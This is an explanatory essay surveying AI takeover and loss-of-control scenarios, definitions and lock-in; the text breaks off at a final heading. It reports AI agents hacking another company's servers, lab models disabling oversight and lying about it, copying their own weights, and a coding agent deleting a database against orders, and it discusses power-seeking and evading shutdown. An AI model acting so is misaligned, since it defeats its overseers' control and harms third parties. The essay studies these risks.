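# Scenarios in which humanity permanently loses control of its future: types and comparison

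## Human control over the future and why it might end

Human beings would lose control of their future if they stopped deciding, by any process, the main course of civilisation and could never resume. Researchers have described many ways this might happen, nearly all involving advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In some scenarios, an AI system seizes power within days. In others, people hand over one decision after another for decades, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take them back. The outcomes range from human extinction to a future in which people are alive and well fed.

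Experts disagree sharply about whether these scenarios deserve attention. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computer science, calls the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", as the philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). The other two winners that year, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, take the threat seriously.

### How people steer civilisation now

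Humans control civilisation only in the loose sense that what states, firms and cultures do depends on what a great many people choose, tolerate and are willing to work for. Nobody steers it in a strict sense. For example, nobody voted on the industrial revolution or on how many people would live in cities.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways people steer economies, states and cultures. They do so explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They also do so implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and payment for labour has made up around 60% for over a century. Human labour therefore accounts for most production, and what people want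 largely determines what the economy produces. Someone in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want an income, and because the buyer's own work provides one.

This arrangement can be unjust, and Kulveit and colleagues do not claim otherwise. States have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide. But even the worst of them needed people to guard the camps, collect taxes and bring in the harvest. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this dependence left people with some influence and brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs. The second claim is a little too strong, since North Korea's rulers survived the famine of the 1990s, but a government that needs its people does have a reason to keep them alive and working.

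Oil states partly show what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for taxing AI before it displaces workers, points to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. A state that lives on oil rents has less incentive to look after its citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI would be in the same position. The paper is wrong that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, since the Saudi and Omani governments spend a good deal of their oil revenue on public services and jobs. But Saudis and Omanis have little say in how they are governed, and this is the more useful part of the comparison because it shows that people can be provided for without having much political influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same point to the whole species, suggesting that people might stay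 numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over the direction of civilisation.

### Agents, training and misalignment

AI matters here because it can do the work, and increasingly make the decisions, for which institutions have so far needed people. Earlier machines either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks. A person using a calculator still has to know which calculations are worth doing, whereas AI systems increasingly choose the calculations as well as do them.

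AI agents are the systems that matter most here. An agent chooses and carries out the many steps of a task with little human direction. It may search the web, write and run programs, send messages and change its plan when a step fails. Agents sometimes go beyond the task as their operators understood it. During a test at the AI company OpenAI in the summer of 2026, agents unexpectedly found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and spent days hacking into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

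Developers train an AI agent rather than writing its goals into it line by line. The agent produces an output, and a training procedure scores it and slightly adjusts the agent's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After a very large number of rounds, the agent may behave as though it had a goal. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, and training can produce such goals in two ways.

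In outer misalignment, the training objective itself is wrong. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), although his machine was programmed rather than trained. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory does what its program calls for, but the number of bottles is a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants.

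In inner misalignment, the training objective is right, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same scores during training. Suppose a handler trains a dog to find drugs in luggage by giving it a treat only when it picks the right bag. If he always packed the drugs himself, the dog may learn to pick bags that smell of him. It would then pass every test in training but fail at the airport, where other people pack the bags. The rule for giving treats was correct, but the training bags let the dog earn them without learning to detect drugs. AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale, because they can observe what a system does but have to infer its goal. Two different goals can produce the same behavior until the system meets a situation that wasn't in its training.

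### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

A badly programmed bottle factory ruins only its owner. To explain how an AI could instead destroy civilisation, most accounts of an AI takeover rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so systems with very different purposes would pursue the same intermediate goals. Bales sets out a short version of the argument, which draws on work by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith. Its premises are as follows.

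1. Some AI systems will be goal-driven, meaning that they select actions because those actions promote a goal. Developers may build them this way on purpose, since it is useful to be able to point a system at a goal, or the trait may emerge in training.
2. Resources, self-preservation and freedom from interference help with a very wide range of goals. Money buys what a project needs, and a system that someone has switched off or retrained can no longer pursue its old goal.
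3. A goal-driven system capable enough to work this out will tend to pursue these things as well, whatever its final goal.
4. More of them usually helps more, so the system will not stop at a modest amount.

If all four premises hold, AI systems built for unrelated purposes will tend to seek a great deal of power, even though no developer gave them that aim. This would be true even if the systems didn't fear death or enjoy ruling.

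The second premise is close to true by definition, at least for resources, because Bales follows Carlsmith in using "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent achieve many kinds of objective. The third is a prediction about how capable systems will behave, and the Hugging Face break-in supports it weakly at best. The agents gained access that their operators had not expected, but that alone does not show that they sought it as a means to some further goal. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which critics can reasonably reject.

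Critics of the argument that AI systems will seek power mainly object that a system need not pursue any goal without limit. An agent booking a flight gains almost nothing from owning a data centre. Acquiring power also takes effort and risks discovery, so a system with a bounded goal will usually do better by simply completing its task. Training might also leave systems with firm restrictions on the means they use, much as most people will not steal even when they would gain from it. Bales mentions that possibility among several others. He guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, because he doubts parts of the argument and expects people to act against the risk.

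One reply is that open-ended goals are common and profitable. People don't set up trading firms to make a fixed sum and then close, and a company that hands its strategy to an AI system will probably want as much profit as the system can find. Another is that even a bounded goal gives a system some reason to avoid being shut down before it finishes. These replies make it plausible that some systems, out of a very large number, would seek far more power than their developers intended, but they do not establish that a typical system would.

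AI systems that seek power may also fail to get it. The argument that they would succeed relies on three developments: AI systems come to outperform people in more and more fields, they come to outnumber people, and people install them in armies and economies before any conflict starts. Bales describes two feedback loops that could speed this up. AI tools help researchers build better AI tools, and profits from AI pay for more research. Diminishing returns could weaken both loops. He argues that even if AI systems did gain a lot of power, the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require them to become extremely powerful, and the evidence for that is speculative.

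### Where the idea came from

The idea that machines might take control from humans is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which argued that machines evolve much as animals do and would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". It is hard to tell how serious Butler was. He called for the destruction of every machine, yet he also expected people to live comfortably under machine rule, as horses and dogs do under human rule, because machines would need people to feed and repair them. Alan Turing returned to Butler's prediction in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes the talk's central line, that at some stage "we should have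 to expect the machines to take control". Wiener added the problem of speed. People may be able to correct a machine in principle and still fail, because it finishes before they understand what it is doing. His evidence was modest. He cited draughts programs that learned from earlier games and beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. The statistician I. J. Good then proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all such activities could design still better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yet the same paper opens with the claim that human survival depends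 on building the machine early. Good was too optimistic about the date, and Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes his judgement that the machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

Bostrom drew much of this together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Miles Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. Most readers took from it the scenario of a single system that improves very quickly and overpowers everyone. From 2019 a growing body of work turned to slower scenarios and to worlds with many AI systems. That year the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI labour might become too fast, too large and too complex for people to oversee. Kulveit and colleagues later built this point into their account of how people could lose influence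 without any seizure of power. Some of this work returned to older ideas. Butler had already imagined people drifting into dependence without a fight. Muehlhauser also quotes a 1966 argument by an author named Cade, who expected the major nations to face a choice between surrendering control to "mechanical ministers" and being dominated by nations that had already done so. By 1970 Good had worked out how a machine might get round an off switch without using force. It could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

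### Five types of scenario

The scenarios in the present literature fall into five types:

- One dominant AI system gains a lead so large that it can overcome all human opposition.
- Many misaligned AI systems, none of them dominant alone, between them end up with the power that people used to hold.
- Human influence shrinks gradually as AI replaces people in the economy, in culture and in the state, although nobody has seized power.
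- Damage from AI accumulates, each harm survivable by itself, until a weakened society meets a shock it cannot withstand and collapses.
- A small group of people uses AI in place of the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed, and governs without regard to everyone else.

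## What counts as losing control

"Loss of control" has two meanings in writing about AI. People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer direct it or switch it off. Humanity loses control of its future when people no longer decide, by any process, the main course of civilisation. Laws and official reports mostly define the term in the first sense. Either kind of loss can happen without the other.

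When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they went well beyond what their operators had expected, but the incident did not alter humanity's long-term future. An AI system outside its operators' control threatens that future only if it can also do lasting damage and resist attempts to stop it.

Humanity could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner told it to. Suppose a company tells its system to cut costs, and the system replaces most of the staff. A ministry uses another to approve permits faster, and after a few years no official understands how the approvals work. Each owner could switch the system off but would then lose ground to rivals who kept theirs running. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world like this, in which people lose their influence without any AI system seizing it. Safety engineers know the pattern from other industries. *STAMP/STPA Informed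 Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies an established hazard analysis method to AI and points out that every AI in a larger system may work just as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard. An obedient AI could also help somebody build a weapon that kills everyone.

### Official definitions

The European Union's Code of Practice, which helps developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act, defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible sources includes deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The definition sets no minimum harm or duration. Read literally, it covers a model that occasionally ignores an instruction, because nobody can reliably direct such a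 model.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, defines loss of control more narrowly, and its wording has changed. In the 2025 edition, AI systems had to be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether an episode counts if people could recover at enormous expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes such episodes. Its definition, which Gruetzemacher (2026) quotes in full in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

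The new wording is clearer, but it covers both an AI outbreak that took five years and a trillion dollars to contain and one that nobody could ever contain. Only the second could permanently end human control of the future. Gruetzemacher separates the two because a response plan is useful only where recovery is possible. He adds that an irrecoverable loss would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, since people might survive on the margins of a world they no longer controlled.

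Other definitions vary even more. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 seems to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. By contrast, the Gladstone Action Plan (2024) reserves the term for a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Stix and colleagues found that definitions also differ on whether the system must be more intelligent than people, and on whether people lose control or only oversight. Usage in older industries did not help settle the meaning. In the car industry, loss of control can mean a skid that takes a vehicle off the driver's intended path, and in pharmaceuticals it can mean the unchecked spread of a latent infection.

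RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommends that governments agree on a shared definition with criteria for detection. A definition that suits emergency services may still be a poor guide to whether humanity has lost control of its future, because those services need an event they can detect and respond to.

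### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, AI systems work against human oversight. They might deceive the people who monitor them, disable the monitoring or copy themselves to computers their developers cannot reach. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important work that they stop exercising meaningful oversight, even if no system resists it.

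The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on the active form, which it says depends on three conditions. AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must have a tendency to use that capability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. The relevant capabilities include carrying out long plans, deceiving and persuading people, and recognising when they are being tested. The tendency might come from misalignment or from someone instructing a system to escape. Opportunity depends on what the system can access and what it is allowed to do. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing might be able to rent servers for copies of itself, but a customer service chatbot would not.

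Researchers have produced crude versions of this behaviour in the laboratory. When they told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In one experiment, researchers gave a model access to files described as its own code and weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the model copied them to new servers. These experiments show what models can do in situations designed to bring out the behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence of what models would do unprompted. The Report, published in February 2026, also judged that agents could not yet work alone for long enough to cause a serious loss of control. That judgement was soon out of date, because the Hugging Face break-in a few months later went on for days.

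The evidence on passive loss comes from studies of people at work. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when the correction took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors were about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided three months after they began using AI support. These results are limited evidence about whole civilisations, but together they suggest how dependence could deepen, as people check AI systems less and become less able to check them.

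Passive loss of control can be slow or fast. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology expect loss of control to emerge gradually. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where an AI system deliberately undermines people, from accidental loss, which includes cases where AI systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene. These systems could exhaust a power grid or drain a financial market before their operators understood what was happening.

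The official definitions fit the passive form of losing control poorly. A society that depends on AI may still be able to shut down any particular model, so under the EU's wording it has not lost control. But that ability is of little use if shutting down all the models would starve the cities. The 2026 Report's phrase "extremely costly" comes closer to describing this situation, but its definition also requires that the systems operate outside anyone's control, and here each system may have an operator who is satisfied with it.

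### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues tried to work out what people mean by loss of control from the scenarios they describe. They searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for passages explaining in some detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. Forty of the scenarios fitted at least one of four official definitions of the term, but only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate what the outcome would cost. Four of these ended in human extinction, two involved engineered pandemics and two involved damage to critical infrastructure. The remaining four involved a large war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

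The team wanted to plot each scenario on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which Stix and colleagues compare to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones up again. They used economic cost as a stand-in for both, and converted it to a score with the formula

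score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that a cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71.

From the result they derived three degrees.

- A deviation does some harm but is easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion. This line comes from a US government threshold of $1 billion for national-level cyberattacks on data, which the team adjusted for inflation.
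- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people manage to take the systems offline.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. All four scenarios here are extinctions.

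Stix and colleagues conclude that deviations should not count as loss of control, because no concrete scenario in the literature was that mild. This reasonably describes how researchers use the term, but people who write scenarios have reason to choose dramatic ones.

The use of economic cost is a bigger problem. Stix and colleagues gave each scenario the same estimate for severity and for persistence, so every point falls on a diagonal line and the graph effectively has one axis. It cannot show an event that is mild but permanent, or terrible but brief. They call cost an imperfect proxy and invite others to improve on it. They also left out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature", which makes strict loss of control look like another name for extinction. If people were rich and healthy but had no say in their civilisation's course, their disempowerment would add nothing to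 the economic cost and might even lower it. The three categories are useful for comparing degrees of disaster, but not for determining whether humans still control their future.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

None of these definitions explains what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so long as the goals "are not a foregone conclusion". Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because the sun will rise whether or not anyone wants it to. Influence over other things is not enough for control either. In the paper's example, a farmer has a great harvest but stays hungry because they cannot cook.

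The party in control can be one person, a company, a state or a looser group such as the world's mathematicians. To be in control, it needs four things.

1. It must be able to set goals and change them. This fails when a group cannot agree on anything, fixes on something it cannot reach or cannot give up a goal that no longer serves it. It fails completely if the group ceases to exist.
2. It needs a working control loop, which means finding out what is happening, deciding what to do, acting, and then checking the result. The loop breaks when information arrives late or distorted, when the people in charge cannot make up their minds, or when they act at the wrong moment.
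3. It needs requisite variety, a term from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby for enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. An office heating system with a perfect thermostat still fails in a blizzard if the boiler is too weak. A powerful boiler fails too if the thermostat takes a reading once a year.
4. The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company depends on drivers who want to reach their stops on time, and it may pay bonuses to make sure they do. Goals come apart when nobody states them clearly, when they drift over the years or when people pursue a proxy goal. Air Canada ran into a small version of this when its chatbot offered a discount against company policy.

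AI can undermine any of these without gaining control of anything. Chin and colleagues mention courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can handle. The judges can no longer reliably find out who did what, even though no AI has taken over the court. This example helps in thinking about scenarios where people lose power and no identifiable AI system ends up holding it.

The definition is very broad, however. By this definition people have always been losing control of things, as Chin and colleagues accept, and most of the losses have nothing to do with the fate of civilisation. They respond that control depends on who has it and at what level. A driver may lose control of a route while the company still delivers its parcels. Applying the definition to the future means taking humanity as the group and the general direction of civilisation as the goal, and then asking whether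 the loss would be permanent.

People who lower their expectations are also hard to classify. Someone who learns to want only what is on offer will reliably get it, and so might seem to be in control. Chin and colleagues partly address this by counting it as a failure when people lose the ability to set goals in some area of life. But an outsider may find it hard to tell them from people who are simply content.

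### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales argues that AI systems could gain power without humans losing it, because power over people differs from power to do things. Power over people is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, so nobody can have it unless someone else is subject to it. But one person can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich while the patients become healthy. Instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to seek power to do things. Concluding that humans would lose power as a result requires further premises, which differ among the three forms of disempowerment that Bales describes.

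Domination is illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach has power over the players, but they consent to it and the coach uses it for their benefit, so it isn't domination. Anyone who argues that powerful AI systems would actively dominate humans has to explain why they would do so. They might want human labour, or they might fear that people would switch them off or build a competitor. Either motive requires what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, in which AI systems are strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their work or fear their interference.

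The argument is also simplest if force works better than trade, but Bales doubts that it does. Even the winner of a war loses resources, and humans under attack would fight back, perhaps with AI systems on their side. An AI that paid people for their work might not dominate them, if benefiting from the arrangement is enough to rule out domination. Bales thinks the AI would still dominate them if it held power over them for its own purposes.

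Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a good daily life, for instance to find food and shelter or form relationships. The argument that AI could cause this depends on some systems having broadly-scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large scales and can never be fully satisfied. A system that has to advise on one stock trade within the next minute needs very little, but one that tries to make as much money as possible forever could always use more land, energy and materials, including those people need to live. This argument does not need a Goldilocks zone, because an AI system might take the land whether or not it had anything to gain or fear from the people there. Even modest systems could have the same effect if there were enough of them, as locusts can strip a field although each eats little.

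Disenfranchisement, the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, comes closest to loss of control over the future. Bales counts any human process as influence, even the whims of one dictator. If a few people ruled through AI, humanity would therefore not be disenfranchised in his sense, although nearly everyone would lose their say.

Broadly-scoped goals matter here too, since a system with a small task has no use for civilisation as a whole. A system with vast goals might direct civilisation through its power over people, or take so many resources that people could not build a civilisation worth having. Bales also describes a possibility in which humans keep the Earth and live well on it while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone out of slight concern for people, or because people had weapons that made an attack too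 risky. He leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, because people would still run a flourishing society of their own.

These premises show why Bales thinks the radical forms of disempowerment need extremely powerful AI. He accepts that the case is relatively strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and pursue goals of almost unlimited scope without restraint. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, tend to believe AI will be like this, but Bales considers the matter unsettled.

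His conclusion applies to takeover, where AI systems actively seize power. It is less reassuring about passive loss of control, where people hand over their influence themselves, because this can happen without any AI system seeking that influence or overpowering anyone.

### Three test cases

In 2025 a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database, although its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. On a literal reading of the EU Code, this was a loss of control because the user could not reliably direct the system. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such incidents, since the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, one with a significant impact on the European market. They class the incident as a deviation. The Safety Report's definition excludes it because people regained control easily. Chin and colleagues' framework gives the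 most natural description, in which the company briefly lost control only of its data. The incident may still be a warning sign, but it did not threaten humanity's control of its future.

Suppose instead that an AI guardian runs the world, refuses all orders and looks after people better than any government ever has. Under both official definitions this is a loss of control, since nobody can direct the guardian or shut it down. It would not appear on Stix and colleagues' graph, because it has no economic cost. In Bales's terms, the guardian disenfranchises humanity without incapacitating anyone. It may also dominate people even if it never mistreats them, because it could turn on them at any time and they could not stop it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Bales cites, argues that people should want to avoid such power even when nobody uses it against them. The guardian is also not much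 like the basketball coach, whose players gave their consent.

Chin and colleagues' definition gives the same answer, though less obviously. If the guardian will provide food, health and peace whatever people do, then people enjoy these goods without controlling them, just as they do not control the sunrise. Humans in this world have therefore lost control of their future. Whether they are worse off is a separate question, on which authors disagree. Barrett and colleagues cite Gomez (2025) for the view that loss of control is a harm in itself. More commonly, authors regard it as a dangerous condition that may or may not lead to harm.

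The hardest case to classify is a democracy whose citizens still vote in every election but follow AI advice on whom to vote for and on everything else. Every model has an operator who can shut it down, and any citizen may ignore the advice. Neither official definition clearly applies. Bales considers AI systems that steer civilisation indirectly by shaping what people want and believe, and concludes that this is not disenfranchisement, though it raises similar issues.

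He may be drawing the line too narrowly. People can take advice and stay in control. A patient who always does what her doctor recommends is still deciding, provided she could recognise a bad doctor and find a better one. The citizens are in the same position only if they could notice bad advice and manage without it, and they might not be able to. The 2026 Safety Report cites a study in which people who used a chatbot to help them write moved closer to the opinions it had suggested. If AI advice also shapes the standards by which people judge AI advice, they can no longer detect when it goes wrong or choose a different goal, and their votes only repeat what the systems recommended. Humans can then fairly be said to have lost control, even though every institution looks the same as before. It would be very hard to say when this happened, which is why Stix and colleagues call loss of control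 a "creeping problem".

### Whether humans ever had control, and whether they should

Some critics reply that humanity cannot lose control because it never had any. Chin and colleagues attribute this objection to Lee (2021). They respond at more length to Watson and Brezovec (2025), who compare political systems to turbulent ecologies and hold that outsiders can disturb such systems but never command them. Watson and Brezovec recommend "attunement", which means learning how a system works and shaping the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues answer that this is very close to what they mean by control. A delivery company, for example, controls its drivers in this sense when it sets their routes and offers them a bonus.

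Humanity would lose control of its future if people lost the scattered influence they have now. Hungry people can bring down a government, for example, and they would lose that power in a world where nothing they did had any effect. This would count as losing control even if humanity had never been in charge as a whole. The critics are right that it has hardly ever chosen a goal collectively and pursued it, with the eradication of smallpox being one of very few examples.

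The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) questions whether control is worth having. In Chin and colleagues' summary, he argues that self-control is usually good but control over others often isn't, with slavery as the obvious example. Some kinds of control over AI systems might therefore be wrong, most clearly if those systems have interests that matter morally. Vacek (2023) replies that people should want considerable control over AI, within limits. Nyholm's point is a good reason not to treat total control of every AI system as the ideal. It is a weaker objection to human control of the future, which on Chin and colleagues' account does not require people to control AI systems directly.

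The two could still conflict. Bales allows that if AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have most of the influence over a shared civilisation. He adds that this would not make it desirable to create such systems.

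## When a loss of control is permanent

Whether human control is worth having matters far more if people cannot get it back once they lose it. Some nations have lost control of their affairs to invaders and regained it a generation later. Philosophers of existential risk study outcomes that nobody can ever reverse, and their categories help clarify what would count as a permanent loss.

### Existential catastrophe

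Bostrom gave the standard definition of existential risk in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It is a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe happens when such a threat comes true. Whether an event qualifies depends on what people could still achieve afterwards, so a plague that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

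Bostrom distinguishes four classes of catastrophe. He defines them in terms of technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could ever have.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it.
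- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

A loss of control could lead to any of these. Most takeover scenarios fit best under flawed realisation, because AI systems that displaced people would probably go on developing technology. This may include scenarios in which everyone dies, since Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, and machines might qualify.

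*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts catastrophes by the kind of world they lock in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world with civilisation intact but stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). If people survived a permanent loss of control and civilisation carried on without their direction, the outcome would belong in the last category, provided it was bad enough.

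Ord further divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum wiki entry *Dystopia* (2023) gives examples. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes an enforced dystopia, which some people want and impose on the rest. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined one where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but none can safely be the first to stop. Passive loss of control could trap companies and ministries in a similar way.

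Most people in a desired dystopia welcome it. One example comes from Bostrom, who imagined a future in which people hand over so much work to digital minds that no conscious beings remain. The economy could still produce brilliant inventions, but there would be no one whose life could go well or badly. This kind of dystopia might be the hardest to escape because its inhabitants would see no reason to try.

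### Catastrophe and loss of control come apart

An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not transfer power to anyone. Human control would end only because no people or civilisation would be left. Humans could also ruin their own prospects while fully in charge. According to the EA Forum entry, classical utilitarianism might count even a world where everyone permanently lived like the most privileged citizens of today's rich countries as a dystopia, because it would be far less happy than the best possible world. Few people would say that its inhabitants had lost control.

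Humans could also lose control without losing most of what makes the future valuable, as they would under the benevolent AI guardian in the earlier test case. Someone who thinks self-government is a large part of that value would still call this a catastrophe.

A voluntary handover is harder to classify. If voters give an AI council power over the economy for ten years but can dismiss it at any time, they have delegated a task and kept control. If they make the appointment irrevocable, later generations will have no control, even though humans made the decision. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that advanced AI could make such arrangements possible by letting people enter strongly binding commitments of indefinite length, including a world constitution. People would keep control under a constitution they could still amend by voting, however long it lasted. Whether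 an irrevocable handover was also a catastrophe would depend on what the council did.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. AI systems that took over would probably go on building a civilisation too. Anyone who says that a takeover would make the very long-term future worse therefore has to judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, which does not follow from humans' loss of control alone. MacAskill suspects most readers will agree with that judgement, and they would have good reason to if the systems cared about nothing that people value.

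### A small chance of recovery adds up

Suppose that people have lost control but have a 1% chance of regaining it each year, however long they have already waited. The probability that control is still lost after *n* years is

P(still lost) = 0.99ⁿ

An order with a 1% chance of ending each year has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 years and a 0.7% chance of lasting 500. It would almost certainly end, even if it seemed permanent to everyone born under it. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the probability of survival would fall to 0.7% after 5,000 years instead of 500.

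For a loss to be permanent, the yearly chance of recovery therefore has to fall towards zero, and do so fast enough. If it started at 1% and halved every 50 years, people would have a nearly even chance of never regaining control. If the chance in year *n* were instead 1/(100 + *n*), which also starts near 1% and shrinks towards zero, the probability that control was still lost after *n* years would be 100/(100 + *n*). That is 50% after a century, 10% after 900 years and 1% after 9,900, so recovery would come eventually. In general, a loss has some probability of lasting forever only if the yearly chances of recovery, added up over all future years, have a finite sum.

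These rates are invented, and nobody has measured a real one. People living through a loss of control also could not confirm that it was permanent, because even after a century they could not tell whether their chance of recovery was zero or they had been unlucky so far.

### What lock-in means

Ord defines lock-in roughly as a state of affairs becoming so stable that later people cannot change it. The longest study of the subject, *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), uses a different definition. It counts a feature of the future as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction is a lock-in event by this definition.

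They avoid the word "cannot" because it is often unclear who is supposed to be able to make the change. An AI system built to dislike some reform might be able to carry it out but never do so. MacAskill agrees that such cases are central, but finds "lock-in" an awkward term because no sharp line separates it from other events with lasting effects. *What is lock-in* notes that Riedel had earlier tied lock-in to a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The later definition also covers cases without a singleton, such as many groups setting off to colonise space in different directions and never being able to coordinate again.

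Whether humans still control their future under a lasting arrangement depends largely on who refuses to change it. People remain in control if the arrangement lasts a million years because they keep choosing it, but not if AI systems maintain it and people have no say.

### Why past regimes ended

No government has yet reduced its people's chance of change to near zero. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Of the reasons Finnveden and colleagues give for such failures, outside rivals are the most obvious. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their native allies destroyed it. In Japan, the Tokugawa regime largely eliminated firearms and kept a samurai-dominated order going for over 200 years, but the country took up guns again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) uses this case to argue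 that competition has so far shaped the future more than anyone's plans have. Rivals can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

Rulers also die, and their successors want different things. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests a smaller effect, because the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The two claims are compatible, since most dictators may lose power before they grow old, while the deaths of the few who rule for life bring large changes.

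Values also drift, even when nobody tries to change them. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finally, people revolt, and they are much more likely to succeed when soldiers or police join them or decline to stop them.

### How AI could remove each cause

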